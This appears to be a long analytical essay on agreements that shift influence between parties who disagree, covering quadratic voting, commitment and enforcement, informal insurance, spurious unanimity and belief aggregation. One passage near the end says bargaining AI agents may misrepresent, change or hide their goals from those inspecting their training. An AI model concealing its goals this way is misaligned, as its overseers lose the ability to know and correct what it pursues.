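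Lalley and Weyl themselves show in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014) that the assumption that everyone has the same $p$ is false. In a large group, most voters have nearly the same $p$. But when opinion leans one way on average, a rare extremist on the losing side can buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. The chance that a group contains such a person is roughly inversely proportional to its size, and quadratic voting becomes efficient as the number of voters grows without limit. This is little reassurance to two partners, though in Lalley and Weyl's simulations of smaller populations the losses were rarely more than a few percentage points.

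Casella and Sanchez (2022), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, tested simplified versions of storable and quadratic voting on four propositions prepared for California's 2016 ballot. They recruited 647 Californians online and asked them to divide 100 points among the propositions by importance. About half then received one bonus vote on top of their ordinary votes. The others could cast either four ordinary votes or fewer, heavier ones. Neither scheme changed the result on any proposition, so the researchers drew 10,000 new electorates from each group's answers to see what might happen with slightly different voters.

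| | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations in which a minority won at least once | 35% | 30% |
| Share of possible gain achieved | 85% | 98% |
| Share achieved by majority voting in the same group | 71% | 94% |
| Simulations with a minority win in which total welfare fell, using people's actual votes | 28% | 36% |

The first three rows average over several assumptions about how people vote. Both schemes did better than majority voting on average, but the differences in the share of gain achieved were not statistically significant. Minorities won when they shouldn't have in a sizeable fraction of cases. People also concentrated their votes too much. In the quadratic group, 40% put all their votes on a single proposition, though that was the best choice in theory for only 24%. The evidence for these schemes is encouraging but fairly weak.

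Recent work on quadratic voting has mostly found new cases in which it fails. Benhaim, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show in *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* (2025) that it can do worse than a linear price when voters are uncertain, because the rising price discourages better-informed voters from buying enough votes to convey what they know. This matters for partners like Ines and Karl if their disagreement comes partly from evidence that only one of them has.

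The scheme also depends on knowing which accounts belong to the same person. A voter who spends 100 credits from one account gets 10 votes, but the same voter with four accounts of 25 credits gets 20. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) studies this problem in organisations that vote through anonymous online accounts, where one person can open as many as they like. Two separate people can also gain votes by each spending half their credits on the other's favourite project, which multiplies each project's votes by $\sqrt{2}$. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) argues that such deals are more likely when the same voters keep meeting, as the members of a partnership do.

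### Checking that a share does something

*A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (2021) defines a dummy voter as one who is not decisive in any logically possible division of the votes. If an agreement gives out votes, the drafter can list the divisions and look for dummies, as with Luxembourg. If it gives out weights, the drafter can list the tipping points of every decision, work out each party's weight after each possible observation, and check whether any decision would change if that weight were zero.

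For Ines and Karl, starting with equal weights, the list looks like this:

| Decision | Tipping points for Ines's weight | If firm (Ines has 0.73) | If wet (Ines has 0.22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 0.4 and 0.6 | Guesthouse | Workshop |
| Garden | 0.25 | Ines | Karl |
| Cellar | 0.75 | Karl | Karl |

If the ground is firm, Karl's remaining 27% is just enough to get him the cellar, which would go to Ines if he had no weight. He would have lost the cellar too if Ines had put the probability of firm ground above 90%. If the ground is wet, Ines's 22% gets her nothing she wouldn't get with zero, though she might not guess this from the share the contract promises her.

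Ines may be content with that, because she thinks the ground is unlikely to be wet. If she isn't, the partners could give her the garden whatever the test shows. By their own forecasts, Ines would gain 1.2 points and Karl would lose 1.4, so he would probably want something in return. They could also look for a small decision whose outcome changes at a weight below 0.22, like the jar of cherries that Alice got with a weight of 0.1.

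## Whether influence can be committed in advance

Karl's cellar is safe only while Ines keeps to the contract. Once the drillers report firm ground, both partners have a reason to depart from it. Karl is about to lose the building and wants to renegotiate. Ines is about to get her guesthouse, and if she also deals with the builder, she could take the cellar as well and ignore Karl's remaining 27% of the influence. The plan was efficient by the beliefs they held when they signed, but they now know the result.

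Money is easier to commit than influence, because people can hand it over in advance. If the partners bet €6,000 on the test, each can put that sum in escrow with a lawyer, who can then pay the winner without asking the loser again. Nobody can deposit next month's decision about a building in the same way.

However, they could each deposit a bond, which a partner forfeits by breaking the contract. Suppose that after the result either partner could still force a sale of the plot, and that the sale would be worth 3 points to Karl and 4 to Ines. At €1,000 a point, a bond of slightly more than €3,000 would stop Karl from forcing a sale when the ground is firm, and slightly more than €4,000 would stop Ines when it is wet. Bonds require savings, and someone impartial has to decide whether a partner broke the contract.

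### The price of being able to reopen

Alice and Bob can't interfere with Critch's robot once they have instructed it. Suppose instead that whoever loses the bet on the cake's colour can stop the robot and hold out for an outcome worth $v$ points. Alice and Bob would foresee this and promise the loser that much from the start.

To see what it costs, let the robot cut the cake anywhere, and let its value to each person rise evenly from 0 to 20 over the first half and from 20 to 30 over the second. A slice worth $v$ to the loser then costs the winner only $v/2$. Each of them is 90% sure of winning, so each expects

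$$0.9\left(30-\frac{v}{2}\right)+0.1v = 27-0.35v$$

| What the loser can force | Loser's share of the cake | Winner gets | Each expects beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 30 | 27 |
| 5 | 1/8 | 27.5 | 25.25 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 25 | 23.5 |
| 20 | 1/2 | 20 | 20 |

If the loser can force an even split, the bet has no effect. Alice and Bob would both prefer that neither could reopen the agreement, since each thinks the other is nine times as likely to do so.

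Ines and Karl are worse off than this because they can't divide a building. If either can force a sale until construction starts, Karl must get at least 3 points after a firm result and Ines at least 4 after a wet one. A lottery could provide this. After a firm result, they could build the mixed building with a probability of 1/2 and otherwise build the guesthouse. After a wet result, they could build the mixed building with a probability of 2/3 and otherwise build the workshop. Ines would expect 7.2 points and Karl about 6.0, compared with 8 and 7 if they could fully commit.

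But whoever loses the draw can force a sale too. If the lottery doesn't bind them either, they will build the mixed building whatever the test shows, because at least one of them would rather sell than build any other. The right to force a sale was worth only 3 or 4 points, but it has undone the whole bet. Their easiest remedy may be to have the builder ready to start the day the result arrives.

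### Raising a weight just enough

Economists have studied a closely related problem in villages where households insure one another without courts. In the model of Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, two households have uncertain incomes, and the one with the better year is supposed to help the other. If either refuses, both live on their own incomes from then on, and the one that refused may also face a penalty $P$, such as the disapproval of the neighbours. A household therefore stays in the arrangement as long as

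$$\text{gain this year}+\text{expected later gains}\;\ge\;-P$$

where the gains are relative to living on its own income, and this year's gain is negative for the household that has to pay.

The two households agree about the odds, so with perfect enforcement they would share income according to fixed weights. Ligon and colleagues prove that without perfect enforcement, each combination of incomes has its own range of weights at which both households will stay in the arrangement. An efficient arrangement keeps the current weights if they are within that range. Otherwise it moves them to the nearest end of the range, which raises the weight of the household that wants to leave just enough that it stays.

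In one of their examples, two households each have a one-in-ten chance every year of losing half their income. How well they can insure each other depends on their discount factor, the value they now put on a unit of utility next year. They can't sustain any insurance if it is below 0.855, and they eventually settle on fixed weights and insure each other fully if it is above 0.965. Suppose it is 0.95 and a normal income is 100. By the formulas, a household that loses 50 receives about 23.5, compared with 25 under full insurance. It then pays back about 2 in each normal year, until a year when only one household has a loss. Whichever household that is receives about 23.5, and any earlier debt lapses.

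Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, similarly concluded that an efficient arrangement leads to full risk sharing in the long run if people are patient enough, and never does if they aren't.

The rule extends to parties with different beliefs. They first change the weights according to their forecasts, then move them to the nearest point at which nobody leaves. In the example where Alice and Bob share €100 and have logarithmic utility, Bob's weight after a red cake is 0.1 and he gets €10. If he could leave with €25, his weight would have to rise to 0.25. If Alice could do the same after a green cake, each of them would value the agreement at a sure €67 instead of €72. As with a guaranteed minimum, anyone inferring their forecasts from the later weights would think the forecasts were closer together than they are.

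Patience is less reliable at keeping parties in an agreement when influence follows forecasts. A village household that has a good year may need help in the next one, so it always has something to lose by leaving. A party with bad forecasts may never regain its influence. It is easier to keep in the agreement if it stubbornly holds to those forecasts than if it revises them. If the drilling continues after several firm holes and Karl still puts each hole at 30%, he expects to win his influence back, so he has more reason to stay than if he had learned from the results.

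### Evidence from three villages

Ligon and colleagues tested their model on six years of data from 34 households in Aurepalle, 36 in Shirapur and 36 in Kanzara, all villages in southern India. If the households had insured each other fully, a household's share of village consumption would not have risen with its share of village income. If they had not shared at all, each household's consumption would have changed one for one with its income.

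| Village | Actual change in consumption share per unit change in income share | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Aurepalle | 28% | About 12.5% |
| Shirapur | 12% | About 12.5% |
| Kanzara | 13% | About 13% |

The villagers shared most but not all of their risk, as the model implies. Ligon and colleagues consider the predictions very much in line with the data. That seems fair for two villages but generous for Aurepalle, where the actual response was more than twice the predicted one. Some agreement was to be expected, because Ligon and colleagues had chosen the model's discount factor, risk aversion and penalty to fit changes in consumption shares in the same data.

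With those settings, the model predicted more inequality than the villages had. With other settings, which fitted the level of each household's consumption better, it predicted almost no response to income. It also left out savings, although recorded income in Aurepalle was between 1.6 and 2.9 times consumption. Even so, the version fitted to consumption levels predicted actual consumption better than models of full insurance or no insurance did. In Kanzara, for example, its predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with actual consumption, compared with 0.69 for full insurance and 0.59 for none. This is decent evidence that people sustain partial agreements without courts, but these agreements concerned income and were not bets between people who disagreed.

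### Promises by the powerful

The Coase theorem in economics holds that people who can write enforceable contracts without cost will reach an efficient outcome, regardless of who owns what at the start. *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu, 2002) explains why rulers often can't sell good policies to their citizens through such contracts. The state enforces most contracts, and no one can enforce a contract against whoever controls the state.

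In his model, a ruler can seize anything that citizens produce openly. Suppose a year's open production is worth 20 and takes effort they value at 10, while hidden production is worth 4 after effort. Open production is then worth 6 more after effort, and the ruler could offer to take no more than that. But once the citizens have produced the 20, he can take all of it. They expect this, so they hide what they produce and the extra 6 is lost.

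The ruler could instead give up power in return for a yearly payment, but then he could no longer make the citizens pay. Acemoglu describes this as a commitment problem on both sides. Parties to an agreement about influence face the same problem whenever one of them offers to hand over control in return for a promise that the others will keep taking its interests into account.

Repetition can also help. If the citizens would hide everything permanently after one seizure, the ruler chooses between 20 once and at most 6 a year. He keeps his promise only if his discount factor is at least 0.7. A ruler with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 30% chance of losing power each year has an effective discount factor of only 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so he takes the 20. Acemoglu points out that a tax that discourages production may even be useful, because citizens who kept everything above a fixed tax might produce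 so much that the ruler would seize it.

A ruler who expects to lose office and later regain it has more reason for restraint. Ligon and colleagues discuss a model by Dixit, Grossman and Gul in which two parties alternate in power and whichever governs can divide a fixed pie as it likes. In an efficient arrangement, the governing party still gives the other a share because it may need the same treatment later, so the party out of power keeps some influence. The size of the share depends on past support as well as present strength.

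The political scientist James Fearon applied the commitment problem to war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell made it central in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Suppose a territory will yield 10 a year for ten years, and a war over it would cost each of two states 5. The first state has an even chance of winning today, so it expects 50 − 5 = 45 from fighting. Next year its chance will be only 10%, and fighting for the remaining nine years would be worth 9 − 5 = 4. The second state can offer the first all of this year's yield, but will have no reason to concede more than 4 afterwards. The first state can therefore expect at most 14 from a deal, compared with 45 from fighting, so it attacks now, although a lasting even split would have given each state 50.

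Powell also argued that disputes over things that can't be divided are commitment problems, because the two sides could draw lots if they trusted each other to accept the result. Ines and Karl's lottery failed because they lacked that trust.

Laboratory evidence supports the same conclusion. *The Political Coase Theorem*, an experimental study of bargaining over policy, found that participants reached better outcomes for the group when they had more ways to commit. This held even when only some participants could commit, or when the group first had to redistribute political power.

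### Agreements before a shift in power

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers how rivals might agree to share power before either knows who will win it. Its main example is a deal between the United States and China, made before a possible intelligence explosion, a period in which AI progress speeds up dramatically. Without a deal, one country ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the other with 1. Both have logarithmic utility and put each side's chance of winning at 50%, so each would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the gamble. An even split would give each country 5,000.

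Forethought states that none of its deals depends on disagreement over the odds. The power-sharing deal is insurance, which both sides want because they dislike risk. Other deals work because people value resources more in some circumstances than in others. So the paper isn't evidence for trading on different beliefs, but the parties to its deals face the same difficulty in keeping their agreements as parties who trade on different beliefs.

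Waiting for news can shrink the surplus, which is what remains after each side has received enough to give up the gamble. The surplus is 9,800 units at even odds, but it falls to 6,016 if news moves the odds to 90–10 in either direction, and to 879 at 99–1.

Differences in belief can make this sort of deal harder to reach. If each side put its own chance of winning at 70%, each would want at least 631 of the 10,000 units, which leaves most of them to share. If each put it at 95%, each would want at least about 6,310, and no fixed split could satisfy both.

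Enforcement is also harder for insurance than for a bet on influence. Under the power-sharing deal, the winner has to give up resources just when it has become strong enough to refuse. In a bet on influence, the loser has to give something up, so the parties could arrange for control to pass to whoever gains influence, which would keep the loser from reopening the agreement. If Ines deals with the builder after a firm result and Karl does after a wet one, each can carry out the main part of the plan without the other's help. But the loser's remaining weight then depends entirely on the winner's honesty.

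### Third-party enforcement

An outside enforcer can protect both the winner's building and the loser's cellar. The enforcer has to be stronger than the parties, able to find out what happened, and willing to apply the terms. Two property owners can usually find such an enforcer, but two great powers can't.

Even private parties may struggle to trade something they don't have yet. Forethought notes that escrow can't hold future wealth, and that most common-law courts won't let people sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. Rights over joint decisions are also difficult to trade. Most democracies ban the sale of votes, but vote swapping, in which two people each promise to support the other's candidate, is effectively legal in the United States. Forethought knows of no precedent for a swap that depends on an uncertain outcome, but guesses that the law would allow one.

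Forethought suggests that two great powers could build an enforcer together, such as an impartial military run by AI systems that must uphold the treaty. Historically, any force strong enough to enforce such a treaty would itself have been the greatest prize to capture. Forethought hopes that jointly designed AI systems could be tamper-proof and easy to verify. This is a lot to expect of an untested system, and Forethought concedes that decision-makers might find such mechanisms too strange to trust.

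### Repeated small steps

Without an enforcer, the parties can divide a large agreement into small ones, so that cheating once gains little and ends the cooperation. Suppose Alice and Bob face a long series of cakes, make a fresh bet on each with equal starting weights, and go back to even splits for good if anyone reopens a bet. A loser who can force a split gains 20 points today but gives up an expected 7 points on every later cake. With a discount factor of $\delta$, the loser accepts the loss if

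$$\frac{7\delta}{1-\delta}\ge 20$$

This requires $\delta$ to be at least 20/27, or about 0.74. The series must also have no known last cake, because the loser of the last bet would have nothing to gain from honouring it. Finally, Alice and Bob must keep disagreeing. If a run of green cakes persuades Alice that Bob is right, neither expects to gain much from the next bet, so she has little reason not to insist on her half.

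Resetting the weights for each cake is less efficient than letting them build up over the whole series, but it gives the loser a reason to stay.

Forethought proposes something similar for rival powers, which would grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations. This requires that each side can see what the other has, that no single violation is decisive, and that both care enough about the future. The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites, and later also on inspections, to check compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also limited defences, so that each side stayed vulnerable to retaliation. The approach could fail if one side can secretly build technology that lets it pull ahead.

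Limiting how long an agreement lasts is another way to make it smaller. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, which may have helped countries to sign before they knew what the continent was worth. But if one party has grown stronger by the time an agreement expires, it will demand better terms. Both parties may start preparing for the renegotiation early, and the original agreement can break down.

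### Keeping a veto

A party that doesn't trust the others can keep some control. In an extreme case, Alice cuts the cake and Bob chooses a piece. Each gets 20 points without needing the other's honesty, a contract or even an opinion about the colour, but each gives up the 7 points they expected to gain from the bet.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the risk of cheating. Suppose Bob operates the robot, and Alice thinks there is a chance $c$ that he will take the whole cake whatever its colour. The bet is worth $27(1-c)$ to her, so she would do better with a guaranteed half if $c$ is above 26%. Now suppose a veto would keep Bob honest and be worth 10 points to whoever loses the bet. The agreement with the veto would be worth 23.5 to Alice, and she should prefer it to the bet without one if $c$ is above 13%.

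Parties can have good reason to keep vetoes even when another plan would be better for all of them, because that plan is available only if they can hold one another to it. The most efficient arrangement for a married couple might be for one spouse to make every decision while giving full weight to the other's interests, but few people would agree to be the spouse without a say. Countries likewise accept the inefficiency of democratic competition because they don't trust a single ruler to look after everyone. Votes and vetoes also cover decisions that nobody foresaw, whereas the observations a policy depends on have to be specified in advance.

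Forethought suggests a limited way out of an early deal. The parties could agree that a future AI model will void it if the model finds that someone badly misjudged the terms, given what was knowable at the time. Such a mistake is hard to distinguish from ordinary regret at losing. If the loser of the cake bet had a one-in-four chance of persuading the judge to order an even split, the bet would be worth 25.25 to each party instead of 27. That reduction may be acceptable in return for protection against a foolish contract, but it grows as the judge becomes more likely to side with the loser out of sympathy.

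### Building something that carries out the policy

The remaining option, which Critch and Russell assumed, is a machine that carries out the policy while nobody can interfere. Alice and Bob must each be able to check what it will do but unable to alter it, replace it or switch it off. It also needs enough control over the outcome that the parties can't get around it.

Artificial agents might go further and merge. Each could watch the construction of a joint successor, then hand over its resources and shut down, which would leave no loser to reopen the agreement. The method works best if each agent's goals are written explicitly, since the builders can then combine them using the agreed weights. If the agents are neural networks that nobody can interpret, watching the construction doesn't reveal what goals the successor will have.

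Agents would also have a reason to misrepresent their goals, or even to change them. An agent that really became furious without cake could demand more of it. The other side might look for the original goals in records of how the agent was trained, but an agent clever enough to bargain this way may also be clever enough to hide them.

Anthony DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) treats a jointly trained successor as one of the things AIs might bargain over. In his model, two agents can bind themselves before negotiations begin, without having to commit to a fixed demand. An agent could commit to insisting on everything if it can prove that the other would give in, and otherwise to accepting no less than half. It could also make a partial commitment, such as leaving later decisions to a successor with certain principles, or add a procedure for renegotiating if the two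 sides' demands clash.

DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully credible, so the model helps explain how agents might use commitments, but not whether they can make them. It also shows that being able to commit can be dangerous. If Alice binds herself to accept no less than 60% of the starting weight, and Bob does the same before learning that she has, they can't agree on any contract, even though almost any would have been better for both than a fight. The cake bet needs a commitment that takes effect only after both have signed.

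## When a disagreement should not move influence

Even if Alice and Bob can commit perfectly to their bet on the cake, they have a reason to reconsider it. Each expects 27 points from the bet, for a total of 54, but no division of the cake is worth more than 40 points to them combined. The bet actually delivers 30, because one of them gets the whole cake and the other gets nothing.

The bet is worth at least half a cake to Alice only if she puts the chance of red at 2/3 or more, and to Bob only if he puts it at 1/3 or less, so no single opinion about the colour makes the bet good for both of them. Alice expects to gain 7 points and Bob to lose 17, while Bob expects to gain 7 and Alice to lose 17. Both welcome the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong.

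### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, calls this sort of agreement spurious unanimity. He criticizes the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. In Mongin's view, an outside observer needs reasons for ranking one option above another, and a bare preference is not a reason. The observer can only adopt the reasons people have for their preferences, and cannot do so if those reasons contradict each other.

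Mongin imagines an organisation offering to pay for a bridge between a poor country and a richer neighbour. Everyone in the poor country wants the bridge. Some expect it to bring in foreign goods and habits that will sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The others love that way of life and expect it to survive, because they think the country is too small to interest foreign businesses. Mongin concludes that the organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to build the bridge.

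Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) give a starker example in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Two gentlemen can fight a duel at dawn or call it off. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, so each will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6, or about 83%. Each puts his own chance at 85% or more, so both prefer to fight, although the duel is certain to lower their combined utility by 4.

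The same thing can happen when people choose a voting rule. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), some voters want an amendment and others oppose it, and each camp believes that more than two thirds of the electorate agrees with it. Both therefore support a two-thirds rule.

None of this proves that the duel or the bridge is a bad idea. Mongin says that spurious unanimity doesn't commit the observer to the opposite preference, and Gilboa and his co-authors make the same point about the duel. Under the objection, Alice and Bob's agreement no longer counts as an argument for their bet, but anyone who wants to rule the bet out needs a further argument.

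### Is there a forecast they could share?

In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose two conditions for when agreement should count. Everyone affected must expect to do better under one plan than under another, given their own beliefs. There must also be at least one belief, which nobody has to actually hold, that would lead all of them to expect this if they shared it.

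A deal between people who disagree can pass the test as long as the deal doesn't depend on their disagreement. In one example, Agnes has an idea for a company that will either make $10 million or lose the $1 million invested in it. She puts the chance of success at 90% but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry puts the chance at only 30% but is happy to invest the million for half the profit. Both would still want the deal if they agreed that the chance was 30%, or that it was 90%.

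Ines and Karl's plot shows how much depends on what one compares a plan with.

| Plan | Compared with | Both prefer it by their own forecasts? | Shared chance of firm ground at which both would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed building | Sale, worth 4 and 3 | Yes | Any |
| Guesthouse if firm, workshop if wet | Sale, worth 4 and 3 | Yes | Between 40% and 70% |
| Guesthouse if firm, workshop if wet | Mixed building | Yes | None |

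Using the drilling test to decide between the guesthouse and the workshop is therefore a real improvement over selling the plot, but it is only a bet if the mixed building is also an option.

Searching through every possible belief would be tedious with more outcomes, but Gilboa and colleagues prove that a suitable shared belief exists exactly when, for every fixed pair of weights, the new plan has the higher weighted sum in at least one state of the world. The cake bet fails this test at equal weights, where its weighted sum is 15 whichever colour comes up and the even split's is 20. It fails at every weight between 1/3 and 2/3, the same fixed weights at which the robot would cut the cake in half after looking at it.

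When both parties prefer a plan that fails the test, their preference also reveals enough about their beliefs for a bookmaker to profit from them. Suppose a bookmaker learns only that Ines and Karl both prefer the guesthouse-or-workshop rule to the mixed building. Ines must then believe the chance of firm ground is above 60%, and Karl must believe the chance of wet ground is above 60%. The bookmaker can offer each of them a €60 ticket that pays €100, hers if the ground is firm and his if it is wet. If they value money at a constant rate, both will buy, and the bookmaker will make €20 whatever the drillers find.

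The test's inventors point out a loophole. Suppose the contract adds that if the cake is blue, Alice and Bob will each get ten cakes. Both are certain it won't be blue. But if both believed it would be, they would prefer the new contract to an even split, so the bet now passes. The researchers could have closed the loophole by requiring the shared belief to be an average of the parties' actual beliefs. They chose not to, because a disagreement shows that at least one party is wrong, and all of them could be.

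The test also leaves the even split and the bet unranked. It never ranks the even split higher, because both parties prefer the bet given their own beliefs.

### Waste under every belief

In *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) tell a story about two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, who argued over whether a pillow contained natural down. Joe was 90% sure that it did, and Bob was 90% sure that it didn't. They bet $100. They had to cut the pillow open to find out, so they agreed that the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each expected to make 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100 = $35. But together they were certain to lose $50, because the bet only moved money between them and settling it destroyed the pillow.

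Under their criterion, a planner evaluates each plan using one belief for everybody, rather than each person's own, and repeats this for every weighted average of the parties' beliefs. A plan that is inefficient every time is belief-neutral inefficient. For the cake, the planner tries every chance of red from 10% to 90%. At 90%, the bet is worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob. Giving Alice a 70% chance of the whole cake, and otherwise cutting it in half, would be worth 27 to her and 6 to him. A similar lottery is better than the bet at every other probability, while no plan is better than the even split for both. So by this criterion the split is efficient and the bet is not.

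The criterion is less strict about bets in money. If Ines and Karl put up the mixed building and bet €6,000 on the ground, the bet doesn't change their total, so the planner finds no waste. The bet would still fail the no-betting test, because there is no shared forecast under which both of them gain. Someone can therefore accept a bet in money if they object to Alice and Bob's bet because it wastes cake, but not if they object because Alice and Bob's beliefs contradict each other.

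For many plans, the criterion gives neither verdict. Suppose Bob is 90% sure that the pillow contains poison, and removing a poisonous pillow would be worth $100 to the public. The bet then produces a total gain if the chance of poison is above 1/3 and a total loss if it is below. Bob puts the chance above 1/3 and Joe puts it below, so the criterion gives no answer, and Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene.

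A more cautious rule gives an answer more often. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* describes a 2013 proposal by Blume, Easley and three co-authors that judges a plan by the lowest expected utility any party would have under any belief in a given set. If the set contains every probability of red from 10% to 90%, the cake bet scores 3 and the even split scores 20. This protects the loser but gives no weight to the winner's gain.

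### Why a group can't have one mind and respect every agreement

All these tests compare particular plans. A group could try something more ambitious: forming a single opinion about the facts and a single set of aims, then acting on them as one rational person would. Hylland and Zeckhauser showed in 1979, in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, that such a group can't also respect everything its members agree on. In Mongin's version, if the members disagree about both facts and values, the group has to adopt one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. With a slightly stronger Pareto principle, no such group is possible.

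The weights in Critch's theorem make it easy to see why. To respect their unanimous preferences, Alice and Bob's robot has to maximise $w_1V_1+w_2V_2$, and after an observation $o$ this weights their utilities in the ratio $w_1P_1(o)$ to $w_2P_2(o)$. If they start equal, that is 9 to 1 after red and 1 to 9 after green. A single person's aims don't change with the colour of a cake, so a group that acted like a single person would need

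$$\frac{w_1P_1(\text{red})}{w_2P_2(\text{red})}=\frac{w_1P_1(\text{green})}{w_2P_2(\text{green})}$$

This is true only if Alice and Bob agree on the odds or one of them has no weight.

Critch keeps the Pareto principle in full and gives up the requirement that a group act on one set of probabilities and utilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler keep that requirement and apply the principle only to options whose chances everyone agrees on, such as a bet on a coin toss. They prove that the group's probabilities are then a weighted average of its members' probabilities, and its utilities a weighted sum of theirs. Such a group would never choose the cake bet, because its weights stay fixed.

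Averaging beliefs has its own problems. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn and put it back, without seeing the other's ball. 10% of the balls are white, and both people draw a white one. Each knows that the number of white balls drawn is even only if the other also drew white, so each puts the chance of an even number at 10%. The average is also 10%. But an observer who hears both answers can work out that both people drew white, so the number is certainly even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a related problem with the restricted principle, which can require a group to adopt a preference that all its members would drop if they pooled what they know. Parties therefore have good reason to share information before they sign.

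Recent work has not removed the difficulty. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) allows preferences more general than expected utility and finds that it is still hard to respect unanimity without ignoring someone. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, let each person hold a range of beliefs instead of one. They describe two politicians who accept the same range and still reach a spurious agreement, so they apply unanimity only where people share tastes. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) develops the belief-neutral approach for a planner who worries that people's beliefs are mistaken. Alice and Bob fit neither Kurata and Nakamura's condition nor the restricted principle, because they want different people to have the cake and disagree about its colour.

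### How quickly the worse forecaster loses

A long agreement repeats the bet many times, and small errors add up. The rate depends on relative entropy, a measure of how far a forecast is from the truth. If an event's true chance is $q$ and a party puts it at $p$, the relative entropy is

$$D(q\,\|\,p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The divergence $D(q\,\|\,p_i)$ measures the error of party $i$'s forecast $p_i$ against the true distribution $q$, and is zero for a perfect forecast. With each observation, the logarithm of the ratio of the first party's weight to the second's rises on average by $D(q\,\|\,p_2)-D(q\,\|\,p_1)$.

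Suppose the true chance is 0.6, one party believes 0.6 and the other believes 0.5. They start with equal weights, and neither changes its forecast. On average, each observation raises the logarithm of the ratio of the first party's weight to the second's by 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or about 0.02. After 200 observations the logarithm has typically risen by about 4, and the first party has about 56 times as much weight as the second.

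| Observations | Second party's weight in a typical run | Chance that the second party is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27% | 23% |
| 100 | 12% | 18% |
| 200 | 2% | 9% |
| 500 | 0.004% | 1% |

The last column is a reason for caution in the early stages, because after 100 observations the party with the wrong forecast still has nearly a one-in-five chance of holding more influence than the party with the right one. Later, the danger is that a party loses practically all its influence over a mistake of ten percentage points, which many careful people would make. The second party has no reason to expect this when it signs, because its own forecast implies that the first party will lose influence at almost the same rate.

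Economists have asked whether markets ruin bad forecasters in the same way. In *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), Alvaro Sandroni showed that they do if people choose how much to save and are equally patient. In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Lawrence Blume and David Easley proved a more general result for economies whose total consumption stays within bounds. In any Pareto optimal allocation, long-run survival depends only on beliefs and patience, not on attitudes to risk.

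Patience can make up for a bad forecast. In Blume and Easley's result, who outlasts whom depends on the logarithm of each person's discount factor minus the relative entropy of their forecast. Someone who puts the probability of an event at 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.97 would therefore outlast someone who correctly puts it at 0.6 and has a discount factor of 0.95. The same arithmetic applies to influence over later decisions if the parties discount the future differently, because a patient party still cares about those decisions when an impatient one hardly does.

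Blume and Easley also found that accurate forecasters need not win when markets are incomplete, meaning that people can't trade on every event. An agreement about influence is similarly incomplete if its policy leaves out an observation that the parties disagree about, because making that observation then can't shift any weight between them. Parties who want to limit their losses can therefore decide in advance which disagreements their contract will ignore.

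### Reasons to let influence move anyway

Alice could reply that the cake bet is only her and Bob's business. She has considered his opinion and kept her own, and a rule that overrides them both for their own good is paternalistic. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept the word but call their version "collective paternalism", because it doesn't involve judging any one person's choice to be a mistake. They also require the planner to be sure that some people's beliefs are distorted, for instance by overconfidence, and they exclude people who reason well from different starting points. Critch and Russell's parties belong to that second group. The belief-neutral criterion was designed for a planner with evidence of bias, and Alice and Bob's disagreement alone is not evidence that either is biased.

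An agreement between two people usually has no planner, so the tests are more useful as questions Alice and Bob can ask themselves before they sign.

Another defence of moving influence is that it rewards accuracy. It gives parties a reason to study the facts, and because the policy measures each party's gains by that party's own beliefs, later decisions depend increasingly on the better forecasts. In his conversation with Filan, Critch granted that the stock market has this merit but complained that it concentrates resources among people and institutions that are good at predicting it. Filan answered that someone who knows nothing about individual companies can buy a fund that holds the whole market. A party to an agreement can get similar protection by giving real credence to the other side's forecast. Still, being right about the ground gives Ines no obvious moral claim to have her interests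 count for more.

Another argument comes from how a single person learns. Suppose two sisters who both want the guesthouse split Ines's share of the influence equally. One thinks the ground is 80% likely to be firm, and the other thinks it is 30% likely. If one woman held both views and thought them equally likely to be right, a firm result would raise her confidence in the 80% view from 50% to 73%. Under Critch's rule, the sisters' shares shift in the same way. With fixed weights they stay at 50–50, so the outcome depends on whether the contract counts the sisters as one party or two.

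How people are grouped matters even more when each group puts all its money on the belief with the most support. If Ines and Karl each stake €50 on the result they think more likely, their bets cancel out, but a single owner of the €100 who held their average view, 55% for firm ground, would stake all of it on firm. If everyone instead spreads their money in proportion to their beliefs, as Kelly bettors do, the totals are the same for any grouping. This removes the reason people have, under the majority method, to fight over who belongs to which bloc.

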